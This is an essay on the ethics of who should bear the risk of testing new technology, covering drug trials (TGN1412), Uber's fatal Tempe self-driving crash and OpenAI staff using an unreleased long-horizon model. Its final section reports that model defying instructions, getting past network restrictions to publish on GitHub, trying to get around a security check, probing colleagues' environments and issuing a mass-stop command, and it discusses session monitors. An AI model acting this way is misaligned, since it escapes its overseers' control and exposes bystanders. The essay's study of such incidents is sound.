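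There is still something to be said for taking part. A researcher who shares a risk has a reason to be careful, and other volunteers may find her presence reassuring. Rosalyn Yalow, who won a Nobel Prize in 1977, said that her laboratory used its own members because only they could give truly informed consent. That is a good point about information, but consent must also be free, and a junior researcher may find it hard to refuse when everyone else in the laboratory has volunteered. (The same problem arises when AI companies have their staff use unreleased models first.)

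Many researchers are also unsuitable subjects because of their age, sex or health. Ronald Desrosiers, who was developing an AIDS vaccine, said he had not tried it on himself because he was not at risk of AIDS and so could not benefit. Lawrence Altman, a physician who wrote a history of self-experimentation, thought no law could settle who should go first, because a duty to self-test would push some researchers into taking inappropriate risks and a ban could prevent valuable discoveries.

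### TGN1412: six men in one hour

The best-known failure of a modern phase 1 trial happened in London on 13 March 2006. Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, tested an antibody called TGN1412 on healthy men in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital. The antibody stimulated T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and a type of cancer.

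In the trial of TGN1412, six men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, which Attarwala (2010) notes in *TGN1412* was 500 times less than the 50 milligrams per kilogram that monkeys had tolerated. Staff started the first infusion at 8:00 and another every ten minutes, so all six men on the drug had started it by 9:00.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who later treated the six men, reports that five of them developed severe headaches between 50 and 90 minutes after their infusions. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of signalling proteins that causes inflammation throughout the body. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8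 days and the other for 16. All six survived, though some had lasting injuries.

Attarwala writes that the first man was already showing symptoms when the sixth received the drug. According to the published times, the last man's infusion started an hour after the first man's, so this is possible but not certain. Either way, ten minutes between infusions was far too short for a reaction that took about an hour to appear.

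TeGenero had considered the possibility of a cytokine storm and judged the risk to be low. The Royal Statistical Society found that neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next. The committee did ask how TeGenero had worked out the seemingly high payment, because it worried that money might be inducing people to take part. The volunteers' information sheet said that the doses would be staggered "for practical reasons". As far as the Society could tell, nobody explicitly told them that only two of the eight would get the placebo. The volunteers had consented, but even the experts had not questioned the interval, which mattered most to the volunteers' safety.

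### Why spacing works

The Royal Statistical Society used two imaginary researchers to explain why one bad reaction should change expectations about the next. Jones is certain that a drug has a 0.9% chance of harming any given person. Smith is 99% sure that the chance is 0.1%, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that the drug harms 80% of those who take it. Her overall estimate for the first volunteer is also about 0.9% (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8). If that volunteer falls ill, Jones still expects a 0.9% chance of harm to the second. Smith now thinks that the drug probably harms 80% of those who take it, and her estimate for the second volunteer rises to 71%.

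If six volunteers all take the drug at once, Smith and Jones both expect about 0.054 injuries. If the investigators instead treat one person at a time, wait long enough to see any reaction and stop if someone is hurt, Smith's expected number falls by roughly 70%, to about 0.016, while Jones's only falls to 0.053. Spacing greatly reduces expected injuries when one unknown fault could injure nearly everyone, but hardly reduces them when injuries are independent. If the drug does have such a fault, treating all six at once would injure about five of them, while spacing would limit the number to one.

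Spacing does not help the first volunteer, whose risk is 0.9% either way. Drawing lots for the order would be fairer. Each volunteer's chance of injury before the draw would then be about 0.27%, so all six would have reason to prefer spacing.

Adding people who get a placebo can make a trial look safer without reducing the expected number of injuries. In another of the Society's examples, the acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000, but a drug has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a serious side effect. If the investigators recruit two people and toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, each person's risk falls to 1 in 10,000, but one person still gets the drug, so the expected number of injuries is the same. The Society therefore recommends judging a trial by the expected number of serious side effects, and leaving each volunteer to judge her own risk.

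If Parexel had waited a day after the first man's infusion, five men would probably have escaped injury. Dosing the trial's first group would have taken about a week instead of little more than an hour. The delay would have helped just as much whether the first man was a stranger or TeGenero's chief scientist. Six of the company's own scientists would also have ended up in intensive care if they had taken the drug ten minutes apart.

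Spacing out participants works only if the harm appears before the next person is exposed. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, which animals had tolerated at doses a hundred times higher than patients received. A two-to-four-week pilot study of 43 patients showed no obvious liver damage. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient's liver suddenly failed. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but several others still developed severe liver damage. Five patients died, and two survived only because they received transplants. An interval of a day, or even a month, between patients would not have revealed the problem in time.

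### The rules after TGN1412

The UK regulator suspended the trial the next day. From May 2006 it required additional expert advice before approving a first human trial of any antibody of this type, or of any new molecule that acts on the immune system in a novel way. The government appointed a panel under the medical scientist Gordon Duff. In its interim recommendations, the panel said that in similar trials only one person should receive the first dose, with enough time for reactions to develop before anyone else does (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). The final report in December kept the advice to treat volunteers in sequence and also called for careful thought about whether healthy people should take part at all (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*).

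In 2007, the European Medicines Agency published a guideline on reducing risk in first-in-human trials. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts that the agency revised it after a volunteer died in a 2016 phase 1 trial in Rennes, France.

The Royal Statistical Society added that every healthy volunteer should have insurance. Insurance matters because a trial's sponsor can become insolvent. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reported that TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006, four months after the trial, saying that the disaster had made it impossible to attract investment. The Society did not want to eliminate all risk, however. Starting with minute doses and raising them in minute steps would add years to the development of every drug, and the Society doubted that the public would want that.

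### New technology as a social experiment

Other industries also learn about their products by exposing people to them, usually without calling it an experiment. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) argues that they should recognise it as one. The paper calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks from its record. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a known design is not.

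Van de Poel's argument starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time people know, it may be too entrenched to change. Better prediction helps but will miss some surprises. Van de Poel therefore wants companies and governments to introduce technologies gradually, watch what happens and keep the ability to change course.

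Van de Poel thinks informed consent, which an engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger had proposed for such experiments, doesn't carry over well from medicine. Anyone could veto anything, it may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect, and the information they would need may not exist yet. He instead starts from four broader principles of medical ethics, checks them against the Nuremberg Code and two later codes for research on people, and derives sixteen conditions.

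| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Doing no harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning about risks and benefits first. 2. Monitor data and risks while protecting privacy. 3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. 4. Contain risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. 6. Keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society into the technology. 7. Avoid undermining resilience. |
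| Doing good | 8. Have reason to expect social benefits. 9. Make clear who is responsible for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Inform the subjects. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Let subjects influence the experiment. 13. Let subjects withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Keep vulnerable people out, give them extra protection or make sure that they particularly benefit. 15. Distribute hazards and benefits fairly. 16. Make harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it. |

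Under condition 1, nobody in society should face a risk that the developer could have discovered in a laboratory or field test. The TGN1412 trial may not have met this condition. Peter Lachmann, an immunologist who wrote a chapter of the Royal Statistical Society's report, thought that more extensive tests on mixtures of human cells might have revealed the danger. Conditions 4 and 5, on containing risks and scaling up, limit how many people an unknown fault can affect.

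Condition 11 replaces each person's consent with collective approval. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority could use such approval to sacrifice a minority, so he adds protections for the people in the experiment. They must have some say in how it is set up and run and when it stops (12), and they must be able to leave (13). A developer must exclude especially vulnerable people unless it gives them extra protection or they stand to benefit in particular (14). Condition 15 rules out experiments in which some groups carry all the burdens and get none of the benefits. Condition 16 requires compensation for irreversible harm.

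Van de Poel cites Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code as a duty to avoid death and disabling injury, but his conditions include no equivalent of the article's exception for physicians who also serve as subjects. A developer that uses its own product first can help to satisfy conditions 1 and 5, but this does not justify exposing anyone else to a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable.

The conditions can conflict, and van de Poel treats them as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a blog post on his framework, asks whether any of the conditions are essential and doubts that makers of digital products would accept such a system without major cultural and political change. Drug companies accept one because they can't sell a drug without approval, whereas software companies have usually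 been free to let the market decide.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Van de Poel and three Dutch colleagues have since adapted the conditions to AI, but only for experiments in education. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) turns the sixteen conditions into four procedures: gradual testing, detection of risks and side effects, explaining in advance how the tool should work, and democratic oversight. How strict the procedures are depends on how much of the teaching is automated, rated on a scale from 1 to 6.

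Gradual testing moves from prototypes in a controlled setting to small field experiments, and then to a field experiment with a representative sample of pupils. Dekker and colleagues recommend these steps when a teacher remains in control and would require them from level 4, where the teacher hands some oversight to the system. From that level, researchers would also have to look actively for problems instead of waiting for pupils and teachers to report them. Review of the research also becomes stricter at higher levels. At level 2, an ethics committee and an advisory council of students and professionals are enough. From level 3, either body could refer a case to a public committee, and at level 6, where the teacher has no oversight left, they would have to refer it.

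This gives researchers something they can do, but Dekker and colleagues had not yet tried the procedures. They also say their approach doesn't fully solve the problem of people using a tool for purposes its makers did not intend. Automation also seems to be an incomplete measure of danger. A fully automated arithmetic tutor on a tablet without an internet connection can mislead the pupil who uses it and hardly anyone else. A teacher's assistant with access to the school's email could send private records to hundreds of families, even if a teacher is nominally in charge. It would be sensible to make testing stricter as a system's reach or independence increases.

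### When harm leaves the trial

The main weakness of the comparison with medicine is that an AI system can affect many people who aren't taking part in the test. A drug acts mostly on the person who takes it, so a trial can identify nearly everyone at risk, inform them and watch them closely. There are exceptions, such as Marshall's experiment. *Helicobacter pylori* can spread within families, and he told his wife only after he had drunk the bacteria. But with software that can send messages, change files or run programs, bystanders may be the main people at risk.

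Suppose five volunteers try an AI assistant that manages their email, and each has 200 contacts. The assistant can reach up to 1,000 other people. Even with one volunteer, a faulty assistant could write to 200 people within a minute. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of a test's scale. The developer should also limit what the assistant can do, much as investigators limit the dose in a drug trial. The assistant might first work on a copy of a mailbox without being able to send anything, then write only to the other volunteers, and write to outsiders only after that.

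With this change, conditions 4 and 5 still apply and become more important, because software is contained only if the developer builds a barrier. Conditions 1 and 3 also still apply, but condition 3 has a limit. Stopping the assistant prevents new messages but can't recall a medical record it has already sent, just as stopping fialuridine did not save the patients whose livers it had damaged. Monitoring under condition 2 has to extend beyond the participants, which is difficult because a developer may never hear from a stranger whose data its system has leaked. Parexel's staff, by contrast, had all eight men in one unit.

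The conditions on information and withdrawal (10 and 13) still protect the volunteers but do little for bystanders, who can't leave a test they don't know about. A volunteer can't consent for her contacts any more than a physician can consent for her patients. The developer can't screen bystanders for vulnerability either, so the part of condition 14 that keeps vulnerable people out of the experiment fails. Consent is difficult even among an AI product's ordinary users.

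Bystanders have to rely more on the conditions that can be met without identifying them beforehand. An independent body that can refuse or stop a test can represent them under conditions 11 and 12, if its members include people who could be affected and have no stake in the product. Condition 15 counts against a test that exposes outsiders to risk mainly for the developer's profit. Condition 16 requires compensation for people who suffer irreversible harm. Setting the money aside before the test, through insurance or a fund, would be prudent because the company may not survive an accident.

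## Self-driving cars tested on public roads

A company that tests a self-driving car on a public road puts everyone the car passes at risk, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. The usual precaution is a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over if the software fails. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the software and the safety driver both failed, and an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old who was pushing her bicycle across the road. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the crash as the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car.

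### What the car detected

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and its driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then had to classify her and predict her path.

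| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, later alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
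| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's previous positions, but it discarded them whenever the label changed, so each time it relabelled her, it treated her as a new object. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

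Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard and the safety driver could take over, but the software didn't alert her that it was waiting. If the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to soften the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

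The delay probably mattered less than the wrong labels. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit, the car would still have been going over 30 mph when it reached her even if it had started braking at the beginning of the delay. But in Uber's simulation, a version of the software from six months later identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

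The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to handle competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, which slowed the car enough for her to get clear in 17 of the 20. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

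### The safety driver and her supervisors

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

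Vasquez disputed part of this. She told investigators she was using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators log unusual events, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, part of the distraction came from her job.

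Research cited by the NTSB shows that operators are worse at detecting a machine's failures when failures are rare. The NTSB calls the resulting inattention "automation complacency." Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's whole fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Safety drivers may become less reliable as the software improves. Suppose the driver must intervene once every 1,000 miles and fails to do so one time in 100, causing a crash every 100,000 miles. If better software requires intervention only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver now fails to intervene one time in ten, crashes are as frequent as before.

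Uber could have noticed the problem, because it had cameras pointing at its operators. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, of whom it fired nine and retrained nine. In the autumn of 2017 it also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. The self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber's management had also become complacent, removing the second operator because things were going well.

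### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within 11 days of her death. Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018) reported that neither side disclosed the terms, so it is impossible to tell how much of the family's loss the company covered.

The criminal case took over five years. The Maricopa County prosecutor handed it to Yavapai County because of a possible conflict of interest, as Maricopa County had previously taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, 2019). In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa County (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons for the finding. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and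 a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee (NHPR).

The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal fault, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement.

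Herzberg died. Uber paid her family, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, but only Vasquez was convicted. Uber had chosen the software, the route and the number of operators, and it stood to gain the most from the test. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but she couldn't have brought back the second operator or turned on Volvo's automatic braking system.

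Douglas and colleagues judge blame by whether a party could reasonably have known what would follow. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones while driving. Uber knew that its operators broke the ban. It also knew that people crossed the road in the wrong place, because it trained its operators to look out for them. By that standard, both deserve some of the blame. Criminal liability may require more, but without Polk's reasons nobody can tell what she thought was missing.

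### Three principles for testing in public

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) ask why companies can test safety-critical systems on people who would have much more protection in a drug trial. They call a technology safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, even if its makers sell it as a convenience. They propose that anyone testing such a technology in public should follow three principles from medicine: obtain informed consent, provide the standard of care, and robustly report adverse events. They leave open whether these should be industry standards or law.

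The standard of care is the easiest to apply to Tempe. A medical researcher normally can't take away a proven treatment to try a new one unless the evidence suggests that the new one will be at least as good. Millar and Heppner treat Volvo's emergency braking as the proven treatment, which Uber switched off because of a real technical conflict. But by the time Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. Keeping the safeguard seems to have required mainly engineering time.

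This principle still needs a baseline. US law did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber could legally have tested the same software on an older car without it. A developer shouldn't be able to meet the standard by choosing a worse car. A better baseline would be what people on that road would otherwise face, in this case a Volvo with its emergency braking on and a driver who had a reason to look ahead.

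Better reporting would have helped only if it had covered more than crashes. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, so a public list of crashes might have been reassuring. The 18 phone violations and the operators' encounters with people crossing between crosswalks would have been better warnings.

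Reporting can also tempt companies to improve their numbers in ways that make testing less safe. California required companies to report every disengagement annually. A disengagement occurs when the software stops driving or a person takes over. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk's criticism that a developer could reduce its count by letting the software drive for longer in doubtful situations. Millar and Heppner suggest using reports to halt a test once harm passes an agreed threshold. On public roads, the threshold would have to include near misses, because one based on deaths would stop the test only after someone had died.

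Consent is the hardest principle to apply. Millar and Heppner want people to know that they are part of an experiment, to know its purpose and risks, and to have a meaningful chance to opt out. They don't explain how a pedestrian could opt out. Uber could have put up signs along the route and made its cars easy to recognise. But four signs on the median near the crash site already told pedestrians not to cross there, and Herzberg crossed anyway. Letters to residents would not have reached her, because she had no home address. Her drug use also raises doubts about whether she could have given valid consent that evening.

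Opting out is harder still, because a pedestrian who objects to the cars can do so only by avoiding the street. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on about 500 feet of the road. If each of them had a right to refuse, one person could end testing there, but without that right, a notice would only tell them about a risk they had to accept. The developer can still move tests away from places where many people walk.

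Approval by a public body is the obvious substitute for individual consent, and van de Poel's conditions for experimental technology include it. But such approval wouldn't mean that Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car, had agreed to the test herself, so it seems fair to add a limit on the risk. People who can't refuse a test should face no more danger from the test car than from an ordinary car on the same road. This limit would give pedestrians some of the protection that volunteers get from consent. Uber didn't meet it, because it had replaced a working safeguard with software that was worse in some respects and a safety driver it hardly supervised.

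### The case for testing on roads

Defenders of road testing reply that ordinary cars are dangerous too. After its Tempe investigation, the NTSB testified to the US Senate that 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018, and linked most of those deaths to human error. If self-driving cars could eventually prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 3,700 more deaths. Those victims would be as real as Herzberg, though no one could identify them, and they too would have had no say in how fast the technology developed. Shortly after the crash, Insurance Journal noted that the fallout could stall a technology meant to sharply reduce accidents.

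This is a good reason to develop self-driving cars, but it doesn't justify every way of testing them. A month's pause at one company doesn't necessarily delay the whole technology by a month, and the number of lives saved depends on how soon many people use safe cars. Anyone who defends a particular risk on these grounds has to show that taking it would bring safe cars into wide use sooner. Leaving out a second operator allowed Uber to run more cars, which may have sped up its work slightly. After the crash, all its test cars were off public roads for nine months, and other companies slowed down as well. Even someone who cared only about the speed of development would probably have kept the second operator.

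The defence also needs evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, or at least are likely to become so. That evidence should compare crashes per mile on similar roads, at similar times of day and in similar weather. Uber's cars in Tempe kept off highways and did not drive themselves in heavy rain or snow, so comparing them with the average American driver would have been misleading. The figures should separate harm to people in the car from harm to people outside it, and someone other than the operator should check them.

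A count of crashes without the miles driven can't settle the matter in either direction. Millar and Heppner cite figures from 2023 that implicated Tesla's automated driving systems in 736 crashes since 2019, 17 of them fatal. That sounds like a lot, but Tesla had many more such cars on the road than a company with a small test fleet. (These systems also relied on the driver to supervise them, so the figures say little about cars without a driver.)

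Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. If human drivers kill roughly one person every 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without killing anyone before we could be 95% confident that its death rate was no higher. Uber's cars had completed the Tempe route 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so researchers can compare them sooner, but a car that avoids minor crashes may still fail at something rare, such as recognising a woman with a bicycle at night. Large software updates make the comparison harder still, because miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

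The NTSB doubted that developers could demonstrate safety by testing on the road, and it wanted them to define what a safe system was before they started. Developers can't find every problem in simulations or on closed tracks, so they would still have reason to use public roads. But Uber could have discovered without using a public road that it hadn't designed the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. It already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators, and it could have tested the software with the dummies too.

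### Who rides first and who gives permission

A developer can test its cars first with its own employees on board, then with selected riders, and finally with the public. Uber did not strictly follow this order. It offered free rides early on, then stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to focus on development. Tesla gave unfinished features directly to customers. Millar and Heppner point out that in 2023 Tesla's owner's manual still described many of the cars' automated driving features as beta versions, and that drivers had received no formal training in using them.

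Arizona's rules also focused on who was in the car. A governor's order in 2015 allowed companies to test without applying for permission. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing, among other things, that a car could bring itself to a safe stop if its software failed. The state had no process for checking these statements. Companies with a person in the car didn't have to submit one, so Uber didn't. In effect, the order treated an operator's presence as a safeguard, whether or not anyone made sure the operator was watching the road.

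Other US rules varied in strictness in 2019. California required a permit, and 62 developers had one. Pennsylvania called for at least one person in every test car, but its application process was voluntary. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety reports but did not assess them, and only 16 developers had submitted one. The NTSB recommended making the reports compulsory and having the agency evaluate them. The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require developers to explain in an application how they would deal with crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review the application before the state issued a permit. Such an application would at least have required Uber to explain why it considered one unsupervised operator enough.

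When Herzberg died, Uber had not carried passengers in its self-driving cars for four months, which was cautious if judged only by who was in the car. Vasquez was wearing a seat belt in a large modern car, and she was unhurt. Putting employees in the car first spares paying passengers, but it protects pedestrians only if those employees, however senior, are watching the road.

The changes Uber made afterwards did more to protect people outside the car. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and cut its top speed from 45 to 25 mph, which reduces the energy of an impact by more than two thirds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car carried two operators again. If the operator behind the wheel looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report.

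## Staff as first users: OpenAI's long-running model

By spring 2026, some OpenAI staff were using an unreleased model designed to work alone on a problem for very long periods. In May, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the model also acted against instructions, in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew it, changed the safeguards and then restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, gives the company's account.

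Uber's employees were also the first to ride in its test cars, but this did little to protect pedestrians. Software running on a company's own computers seems easier to keep away from outsiders, so OpenAI's case is a better test of the idea that builders should be the first users.

### What the model did

One incident involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. OpenAI gave its model the problem as an internal evaluation, and the model found a better way to shrink the adjustments to the small model towards the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off the outside internet,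 then submitted an entry.

OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive records, which lowered the count from 3,030 steps to 2,890, cite it. One of them came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, run by the AI company Prime Intellect. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), dated 14 May, reports that Opus held the record at 2,930 steps, ahead of a human baseline of 2,990. But OpenAI lists the 2,990 record among those that cite its model's entry, so the human baseline probably had some help from an unreleased AI system.

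This doesn't seem to have hurt anyone. The contestants got a useful idea, and if anyone lost, it was OpenAI, which gave away a research result. But the contestants were still bystanders to OpenAI's test, because they had not agreed to it. OpenAI could close the entry but couldn't remove the idea from other people's work. If the model had posted a customer's file instead, deleting it might also have come too late.

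In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. A security check blocked its first attempt, so it looked for a way around the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to consider what a whole series of actions is leading to, because each action can look acceptable on its own.

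Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs, but this one often kept trying. A half-hour test would have missed what it did in the contest, and OpenAI says evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods can miss such behaviour. Longer laboratory tests might therefore have found some of these faults before staff used the model for real work. Trying such tests first would be consistent with van de Poel's first condition for experiments with new technology, which is to use other reasonable ways of learning beforehand.

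### The pause and the repairs

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that its models tended to lose track of them in long sessions. A new monitor follows each session from beginning to end and can pause it. Users can also now see more of what the model has done.

The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one of these, the model tried to get into other employees' computing environments for no good reason, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out first. "Low severity" seems generous for these two, because the outcome depended partly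 on luck.

OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access several weeks before the July post. It gave no figures for how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes. It also did not disclose how many employees had access, how long the pause lasted or whether anyone could decline to use the model.

### Why builders should go first

Developers know more about a new model than anyone else and can see more of what it does. OpenAI's researchers could read the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, including its stated intention to get around the security check. A contestant who found the entry on GitHub would not have seen that reasoning and would have thought the entry was just a good idea.

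OpenAI could also stop the test without disrupting service to customers, because the model ran on the company's own systems. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" at the expense of its own progress, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Transformer adds that no law required OpenAI to do it.

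Fairness also supports having staff use the model first. OpenAI had more to gain from early use than anyone outside, since it got a famous mathematical result, a stronger research tool and lessons from the failures. If those who gain should bear the risk, its staff should encounter the model's faults before its customers do. This exposure also gives staff a reason to be careful, because an engineer whose own work is on the same system as the model has a personal interest in how well the sandbox contains it.

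Builders also shouldn't ask others to do what they refuse to do themselves. Suppose a company's engineers won't let a new assistant read their email, but the company offers it to a hospital to manage patient letters. The hospital would want to know that. It would learn much less from the engineers' willingness to use the assistant, since people who believe in a product tend to underrate its dangers, as the history of medical self-experiments suggests.

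The argument is strongest for a person working alone, who would understand the system, profit from it, use it and be able to switch it off. In a large company, different people fill these roles. The researchers who understand the model best may not use it for office work, the shareholders who profit most never use it, and few users can switch it off for everyone else.

### Staff are unlike the public

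A company's employees are mostly adults with technical training who know that a model can be wrong, so they will miss faults that appear only with other kinds of user. If employees hold 1,000 sessions with a model before its release, and a fault shows up in one session in 500, they have about an 86% chance of seeing it at least once. But if the fault appears only when the user is 14, their chance is practically zero, even after another 10,000 sessions.

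One reply is that employees are meant to be only the first testers, with others to follow. They are also better than the public at finding some faults, because they give a model harder tasks and let it run for longer. This reply is strong for this model, whose faults appeared in long technical tasks, but it would be much weaker for a chatbot meant for teenagers.

But employees also miss faults in their own kind of work. OpenAI was already monitoring how its staff used AI to write code. According to IT Brief UK, over five months its automated monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported, as well as some they had not. About 1,000 conversations raised an alert of moderate severity, though many of these involved staff deliberately provoking the model. An OpenAI staff member presented the system in a post titled *How we monitor internal coding agents*, and one commenter in the online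 discussion objected that matching employees' reports is a low bar. The bar is low because employees notice only some of what goes wrong, so a company that relied on their complaints would have a poor idea of how its model behaves.

Internal deployment also allows closer monitoring. The same OpenAI post says that the monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with access to everything the model saw and did, and that the more serious cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. Employees accept this surveillance as part of the job, though they may not have a choice, while customers with confidential business might not accept it.

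### Whether employees can say no

An employee whose team has switched to a new model can hardly keep working without it. If it makes her colleagues twice as fast, she will look slow without it, so her manager doesn't have to threaten her. She may also own shares that she would lose by leaving.

AI researchers, however, are in a better position to refuse than almost anyone else who tests a new product. They understand the risks better than a volunteer in a drug trial does, they earn good salaries and they can usually find another job. This is a fair point when the likely harm is an afternoon's lost work. It is less convincing when the work is distressing, or when the employee is junior or needs the job to keep a visa.

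At OpenAI, enthusiasm for the model probably mattered more than pressure to use it, since people seldom want to refuse a "well loved" system. The more serious problem is that refusing would not have protected them. An employee can decline to use a model, but she can't prevent a colleague's session from trying to get into her computing environment, as happened in the replay. In that respect she is a bystander, even though she works for the company running the test.

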